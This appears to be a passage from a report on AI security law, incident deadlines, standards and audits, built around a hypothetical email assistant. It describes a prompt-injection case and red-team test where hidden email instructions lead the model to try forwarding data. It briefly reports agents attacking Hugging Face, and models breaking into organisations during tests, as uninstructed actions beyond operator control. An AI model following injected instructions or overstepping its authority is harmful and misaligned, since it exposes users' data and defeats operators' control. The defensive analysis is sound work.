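Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the firm must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks such as poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attempts to extract confidential information. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but a CV written to make the model mis-score an applicant fits the description of an input designed to cause mistakes. The firm will have to show that its defences suit the risk, preferably with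 results from adaptive tests.

The CRA can reduce this work. If the tool meets the CRA's cybersecurity requirements and its declaration of conformity covers the protection that Article 15 requires, it also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The security team can then use one threat model and one set of tests for both laws. The rule doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so a tool that scored applicants inconsistently could meet the cybersecurity requirements and still break Article 15.

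The Act will also require the firm and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the supplier must give the firm so that it can comply. The Omnibus added a fine for breaking this rule, which should give a small firm more bargaining power when it asks for notice of version changes.

Many tools won't have to meet these duties for some time. If the firm starts selling its CV tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change. A careful firm would assume that it might, because a new model can alter the tool's behaviour more than months of ordinary engineering can.

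### What to report after a high-risk incident

European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the time limits. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a likely link to its AI system, and within these limits after it, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
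- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious incidents, which include serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This gives incident responders a legal reason to copy an agent's memory before they reset it.

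Incident reports normally go to the national authority where the incident occurred. If one company makes both the model and the system, or the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine, reports generally go to the AI Office instead. A model developer's CV tool and another company's tool built on the same model could therefore have different regulators. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to keep its records. The security team needs to be able to suspend automatic log deletion on the day such an order arrives.

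### Frontier laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

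New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators first passed it with a threshold based on the cost of training, then amended it to match California's revenue figure. Large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private organisations certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The scheme was voluntary and had no revenue threshold. Illinois' SB 315 is another measure aimed at frontier developers. New York's terms changed considerably after the first vote, so companies near these laws' thresholds should check the current text and status.

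Most product firms fall outside all of these laws, because they rent a model or adapt a small one. Their security duties come from other laws, which rarely mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a firm risks enforcement if it advertises its assistant as secure after its own red team has shown otherwise. Every state requires firms to notify people of data breaches. Hospitals and banks have their own rules, which they pass on to suppliers through contracts. Once a listed company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material, it has four business days to disclose it. A small supplier's shortest reporting deadline may well come from its largest customer's contract.

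The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and adds no legal duty, so a company that ignores it faces criticism but no fine. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The UK has no general AI law either. The government's AI update of September 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI, although Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one that month. A product firm's main duty after a leak comes from data protection law, which gives the organisation responsible for the data 72 hours to notify the regulator, much as in the EU.

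### One leak and its deadlines

Suppose an accountancy firm in Lyon uses the email assistant through a desktop app. The assistant's maker rents its model from an American supplier. On Monday night, a hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant send a client's bank letter to a stranger. At 09:00 on Wednesday, the client shows the firm proof that the letter has leaked, and the firm calls the maker at once. At 15:00, the maker's engineers find the hidden instruction in the logs.

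The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Here the accountants are the controller and the assistant's maker is their processor.

| Rule | Who tells whom | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The accountants tell the French data protection authority | They become aware of the leak, Wednesday 09:00 | Saturday 09:00 |
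| GDPR | The maker tells any other customers whose data leaked | It becomes aware of each leak | Without undue delay |
| CRA | The maker tells the national response team and ENISA | It becomes aware of real exploitation, Wednesday 15:00 | Early warning by Thursday 15:00, fuller notification by Saturday 15:00 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Nobody | The assistant isn't high-risk | None |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Probably nobody | The supplier would have to learn of a serious incident involving its model | None unless the case is much larger |
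| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody | This isn't a frontier safety incident | None |

These deadlines all run from when someone discovers the leak, not from the leak itself on Monday night, and they include weekends. If the leak of a bank letter to a stranger puts the client at high risk, the accountants must also tell the client without undue delay. Here the client already knows, but other people named in the letter may not.

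The CRA sets a separate deadline for the final report. If the maker turns off automatic sending at 16:00 on Wednesday, that may count as a workaround, and the report would be due two weeks later. The maker can't wait for a permanent fix for prompt injection before filing it.

Small changes to the facts change the deadlines. If the accountants used only the web version, the CRA probably wouldn't apply, but the EU's NIS2 directive might, and it sets similar deadlines for many larger cloud providers. If the letter had leaked from the model supplier's servers, the supplier would have had to warn the maker, which would then have warned the accountants. If the product were a high-risk CV tool in 2028, a leak of applicants' data could also be a serious incident under Article 73, with a 15-day limit for reporting it.

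The first day is the hardest for the maker because by Thursday afternoon it has to know whether an attacker was involved, whether the app or only the web service was affected, and which other customers received similar emails. It can find out in time only if it logged the retrieved emails and can search them across customers.

### Do overlapping duties slow the response?

The people who fill in these reports are often the ones trying to stop the attack. One small leak can involve two laws, two reporting parties and three authorities, each with its own form. In Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026), the legal consultant Andres Ojaver describes aligning the AI Act with the GDPR, NIS2 and the CRA as a further difficulty. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the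 EU has only given itself more time. Her main complaint is about how much the Act demands of high-risk systems, which the postponement doesn't reduce.

Early reporting can also create a risk. In 2023, dozens of security experts objected to the CRA's 24-hour deadline in an open letter because it would give many authorities details of unfixed flaws. The European Commission says the national team that receives a report may delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances. The experts' objection is especially strong for prompt injection, because an attack on one product may work on others for months.

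The case for mandatory reporting is that companies have been slow to disclose problems voluntarily. Anthropic's earliest break-ins came to light only after about three months, and OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June. A reporting deadline might have helped in OpenAI's case, but only if the law had required staff to treat that alert as an incident.

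Even then, the AI Act might not have applied. It excludes research, testing and development on systems and models before they reach the market, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The laws therefore require the maker of an email app to report quickly, but whether they cover accidents inside a laboratory is much less certain.

Reports also help people outside the company that files them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an early warning system that would let authorities spot harmful patterns. One customer's leaked letter looks like an isolated incident, but if five suppliers reported the same hidden instruction, that would suggest a coordinated campaign. No single supplier could see the pattern, and voluntary disclosure months later would come too late to stop the campaign.

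A duty to report incidents is easier to justify than a requirement to report the same incident separately under several laws. The AI Act already avoids some duplication. Under Article 73, providers of Annex III systems with equivalent duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws, where a company could submit the facts once. That would save time on forms, but staff would still have to decide, often within a day, whether a strange email was an attack.

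## How standards and audits use security evidence

Authorities, customers and auditors who rely on a firm's security tests usually read a summary instead of the tests themselves. The firm arranges this summary under the headings of a published framework or standard. How much readers learn depends on which facts the summary includes.

### Frameworks, standards, controls and evidence

A framework is a voluntary scheme for organising the work. It lists outcomes, and each firm decides how to reach them. A certifiable standard sets requirements precise enough for an outsider to check, and a firm that meets them can get a certificate. A control is a safeguard, such as requiring the email assistant to ask its user before it sends mail outside the company. Evidence is a record that helps someone judge whether a control exists and works.

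NIST publishes documents at several of these levels. One outcome in its general Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is that an organisation identifies improvements through security tests and exercises. Penetration testing, a control in NIST's catalogue SP 800-53, helps achieve that outcome. A report of a test attack on a named version of a product is evidence that the firm carried out the control. A supplier that calls itself "NIST compliant" could mean any of these things, and NIST does not certify organisations for following its frameworks.

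### What the main documents require

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, finalized in January 2023, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The security team contributes most to "measure", where the firm evaluates the system's security and records the result, and to "manage", where it records the risks that remain. The firm itself chooses which attacks to test, how many attempts to make and what success rate to tolerate.

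NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, last updated September 2026) still lists the framework under its original name. Several newer projects have changed their names because an executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the CSF to AI in three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in a firm's own defences, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. For the email assistant's maker, these might mean protecting the assistant, using a model to sort security alerts, and preparing staff for AI-written phishing emails.

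Under "Secure", the draft says that an agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its role needs. It also says that the firm should log every change to a model or its settings, because it can be impossible to predict a change's effects without making it and testing the result. Megas and colleagues set no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

The Profile is still a draft. NIST planned to release a fuller public version in 2026, but in mid-November its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST had more than 1,400 comments to review.

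NIST's control overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to particular kinds of system, are even less complete. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* lists five planned overlays: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. So far NIST has released a concept paper and, in January, an annotated outline for predictive models (NIST, 2026). The email assistant would fall under the overlays for generative assistants and single agents, so its maker has no overlay to follow yet.

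Work on agents is moving faster, though it is mostly in draft. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, with an index that lets testers cite a specific class of attack. In October NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices introduce the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would probably qualify, but a leak through the email assistant wouldn't, because prompt injection counts as an instruction. A firm that records both as "AI incidents" will find it hard to tell which controls failed.

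ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main certifiable standard for managing AI. A firm seeking certification must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, hold management reviews and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, including some for testing, monitoring and event logs. The firm must state which controls it uses and explain why it leaves out the rest. Its security team therefore has to show that a testing process exists, that people follow it, and that the results lead to decisions.

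The European standards body ETSI focuses more on the product. It published baseline security requirements for AI as a technical specification in April 2025 and later turned them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard's 13 principles run from design to disposal. Developers must test before release. They must also treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh security testing, which is useful to anyone whose supplier keeps replacing the model.

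| Document | Type | Latest status | Main evidence from the security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Framework | Final | Security tests and remaining risks |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Guide to applying the CSF to AI | Preliminary draft | Change logs, permissions, red-team findings |
| NIST control overlays | Sets of controls | No finished overlay | Proof that the chosen controls work |
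| NIST taxonomy of attacks on agents | Shared vocabulary | Draft, open for comment until 18 December 2026 | Consistent labels for attacks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | Final | Risk assessments, test records, reviews, corrections |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline requirements | Final | Tests before release and after major updates |

### One test on its way to the audit file

Suppose the maker of the email assistant tests its new confirmation step on 12 October 2026. The testers send version 4.2 of the assistant 300 emails, made up of ten attacks worded 30 ways each. Every email contains hidden instructions to forward a marked phrase to an outside account. In six attempts, the model follows the instructions and calls the send tool. Each time the confirmation question appears, the test script, which plays the user, answers no, and nothing leaves the mailbox. The testers don't have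 time to check whether images in the summaries can carry data out, so they open finding 118 to cover that.

The raw log holds all of this, along with the exact inputs, model version and settings. There is little settled guidance on what such a log should contain. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how its advice on log management should cover model events, provenance and forensic evidence. The log is too long and too sensitive to share, so people summarise it and then condense the summary further.

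| Stage | Typical entry | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | The model tried to send data in 6 of 300 attempts; none left | The attacks' wording and the full conversations |
| Control record | Confirmation before outside mail: tested, effective | The six attempts and the scripted user |
| Risk register | Leak through prompt injection: likelihood low, impact high; owner: product manager | Version, date and number of attempts |
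| Management report | AI security: green; 14 of 15 controls effective | The product, the risk and finding 118 |
| Customer questionnaire | Do you test for prompt injection? Yes | Everything except that a test took place |
| Audit file | Testing policy, one sampled report, a signature; no exceptions | Whether the attacks were any good |

The worst loss comes early, when someone writes "effective" in the control record. The control worked because a script refused every request. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, only 13.6% of people refused a clearly dangerous command. If the assistant's users were equally careless, the leak rate would be

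> 6/300 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 1.7%

and not zero. Those people were approving commands in a coding tool, so the figure may not carry over to email. But nobody who reads the control record would know that there was a question to ask.

Summaries of security evidence leave out some detail deliberately. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft revision of October 2026, describes how risk registers feed an enterprise risk profile, a view of the main risks to the whole organisation. Directors comparing a mail leak with a factory fire need a rating, not 300 log entries. The rating still needs a date and a version number so that readers can tell when it has expired.

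The questionnaire answer is true but almost useless, and some customers can't accept it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, defines assurance in its framework for examiners as evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively", and includes testing and supplier risk under that heading (OCC, 2026). A bank that buys the assistant would therefore want dated results from repeated tests. It would also want to know what the assistant can do, since the OCC says a simple agent with authority to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

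A short statement that travels with the result would prevent most of the damage:

> Assistant 4.2, using the supplier's model of 3 September, was tested on 12 October 2026 against instructions hidden in email text that aimed to send data to an outside address. The test made 300 attempts, using ten attacks in 30 wordings each. The model tried to send data in 6 attempts (2%), but no data left because the scripted user refused every request. Images in summaries were not tested (finding 118, open). The test must be repeated after any change to the model, prompt or tools.

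The statement of the test result contains no attack text, so the firm can show it to customers. The register, the management report and the questionnaire should all link to this statement instead of paraphrasing it. When the supplier replaces the model, the firm can then find every document that depends on the old result with one search.

Firms may want to use an LLM to summarise security evidence. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* describes a draft NIST guide from August 2026, which includes sample prompts for mapping a firm's documents and interview notes to outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST stresses that its examples aren't assurance methods and that qualified people should review the output. Raw logs from injection tests need extra care because they are full of text written to make a model misbehave.

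### What an external auditor sees

A firm that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body. The body's auditors read the firm's documents to see whether it is ready, then return to interview staff and examine a sample of records. The firm must correct any serious failure they find to meet a requirement before it gets the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each of the first two years.

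An auditor who picked finding 118 would ask who owns it, when the fix is due and who agreed to wait. A firm that can't answer these questions has a real problem. But the auditor probably wouldn't attack the assistant, or know whether the ten attacks were strong. Sampling also limits what auditors find. If 5% of a firm's test records are defective and an auditor reads 20 of them, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that none of the 20 is defective.

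Many customers ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountancy firm gives its opinion on a supplier's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over several months, which makes it much better evidence for a product that changes every week.

In both cases the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor known for strictness may lose customers. National accreditation bodies supervise certifiers to counter this, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems.

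The best evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Auditors of AI products face the same commercial pressure, although an injection test is harder to recheck than a smoke reading.

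An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system, which is how a firm makes and checks its decisions about AI. The assistant's maker could hold one while finding 118 stays open, if it had recorded the finding, given it an owner and reviewed it. For this reason, the rules for certification bodies forbid firms from putting the mark on a product. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and in 2026 its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests. That doesn't necessarily mean the auditors made a mistake, because a firm with a sound process can still leave a network connection open.

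A buyer would learn more from a certificate for the product itself than from a management certificate, but a product certificate would apply to only one version, and the next model update could invalidate it. Buyers should therefore check the scope line on a management certificate, since the certificate may cover only one service or office, and ask separately for the latest test statement.

### Evaluators inside frontier laboratories

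Frontier developers are beginning to accept closer inspection. The White House accord and the October federal practices both include external auditors, according to National Law Review. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to let independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could read the raw logs and see failed tests, whereas a certification auditor mostly sees the last row of the table above. They could also notice when a team changed a test after a bad result.

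METR's investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack was a small trial of this kind of access, within limits that OpenAI set. A permanent arrangement would have to settle who chooses what the evaluators see, whether they can publish without permission, who pays them, and whether the company can end their access if it dislikes their findings, which would give them a reason to soften their reports.

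Registration is one way to hold auditors accountable. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required people who carry out certain AI audits to register with a state agency, and would have given the public a way to report misconduct. The model is financial auditing, where firms that audit US-listed companies must register with a public board that also inspects their work. The inspections matter more than the list of registered auditors, because someone has to recheck an audit to find out whether it missed an obvious attack.

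### Does compliance displace security work?

Security engineers often complain that they spend their time describing controls instead of improving them. This work can be a large burden for a small firm. If 20 customers a year each send the assistant's maker a questionnaire with 200 questions, and each answer takes ten minutes, the work takes about 670 hours, more than a third of one engineer's working year. Much of that time produces answers like the "yes" in the table.

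Compliance can also distort the testing that firms do. If a customer asks only whether a firm tests for prompt injection, the firm can say yes after running a fixed list of old attacks, which costs far less than a month of adaptive attacks. Firms that passed audits against older standards have still suffered large breaches. The retailer Target passed an audit against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, and within about three months criminals had stolen the details of some 40 million cards.

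In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) systematically examined three US standards, for tax data, payment cards and the electricity grid, to find what could go wrong in an organisation that followed each one to the letter. They found 148 problems. Experts at organisations that used the standards assessed 49 of these and confirmed 36 in their own systems. The study shows that a fully compliant firm can still be exposed, but it does not show that the firm would have been safer without the standard.

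Defenders of compliance reply that without it many firms would do even less. A requirement gives the security team a budget line and makes the firm name an owner and repeat the test every year. Betancourt (2026) writes in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* that customers, investors and regulators tend to see firms that follow NIST's guidance as more secure. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, regulators and plaintiffs could also come to use the voluntary Profile as a benchmark. Both articles come from law firms, which sell advice on such matters, but a security manager can use the same argument to ask for funding.

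NIST would prefer to drop the priority ranks from the Profile, partly because they could affect budgets. The December 2025 draft ranks each outcome from 1 (high priority) to 3 (foundational). Under "Secure", it gives a 3 to learning from security tests, the outcome that covers red teaming. According to the draft, a 3 doesn't mean low priority, but a finance director may well read it that way. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) acknowledges that organisations may use the Profile to justify requests for resources, and that a low rank could make it harder to fund something a particular firm badly needs.

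Some evidence suggests that security standards help. The UK government reports 92% fewer cyber insurance claims among organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic protection scheme. Careful organisations are more likely to join, so the scheme does not explain the whole difference. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that US healthcare organisations that invested in security before an incident had fewer security failures. The benefit was weaker, but still present, when outside pressure had prompted the investment, which fits the complaint that people do compulsory work with less thought.

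There is less evidence from AI, and it mostly concerns fairness. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so those without a published audit weren't necessarily breaking it. No published study appears to compare successful attacks on products from firms with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

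The two sides mostly describe different requirements. If a firm can satisfy a rule by writing a document, it will write one, and that takes time from its security team. ETSI's rule that a major update needs new security testing is much harder to satisfy with documents alone, and it helps an engineer who wants to delay a launch for a retest. The maker of the email assistant could reasonably adopt ETSI's retesting rule now and put off an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate until a large customer insists on one.
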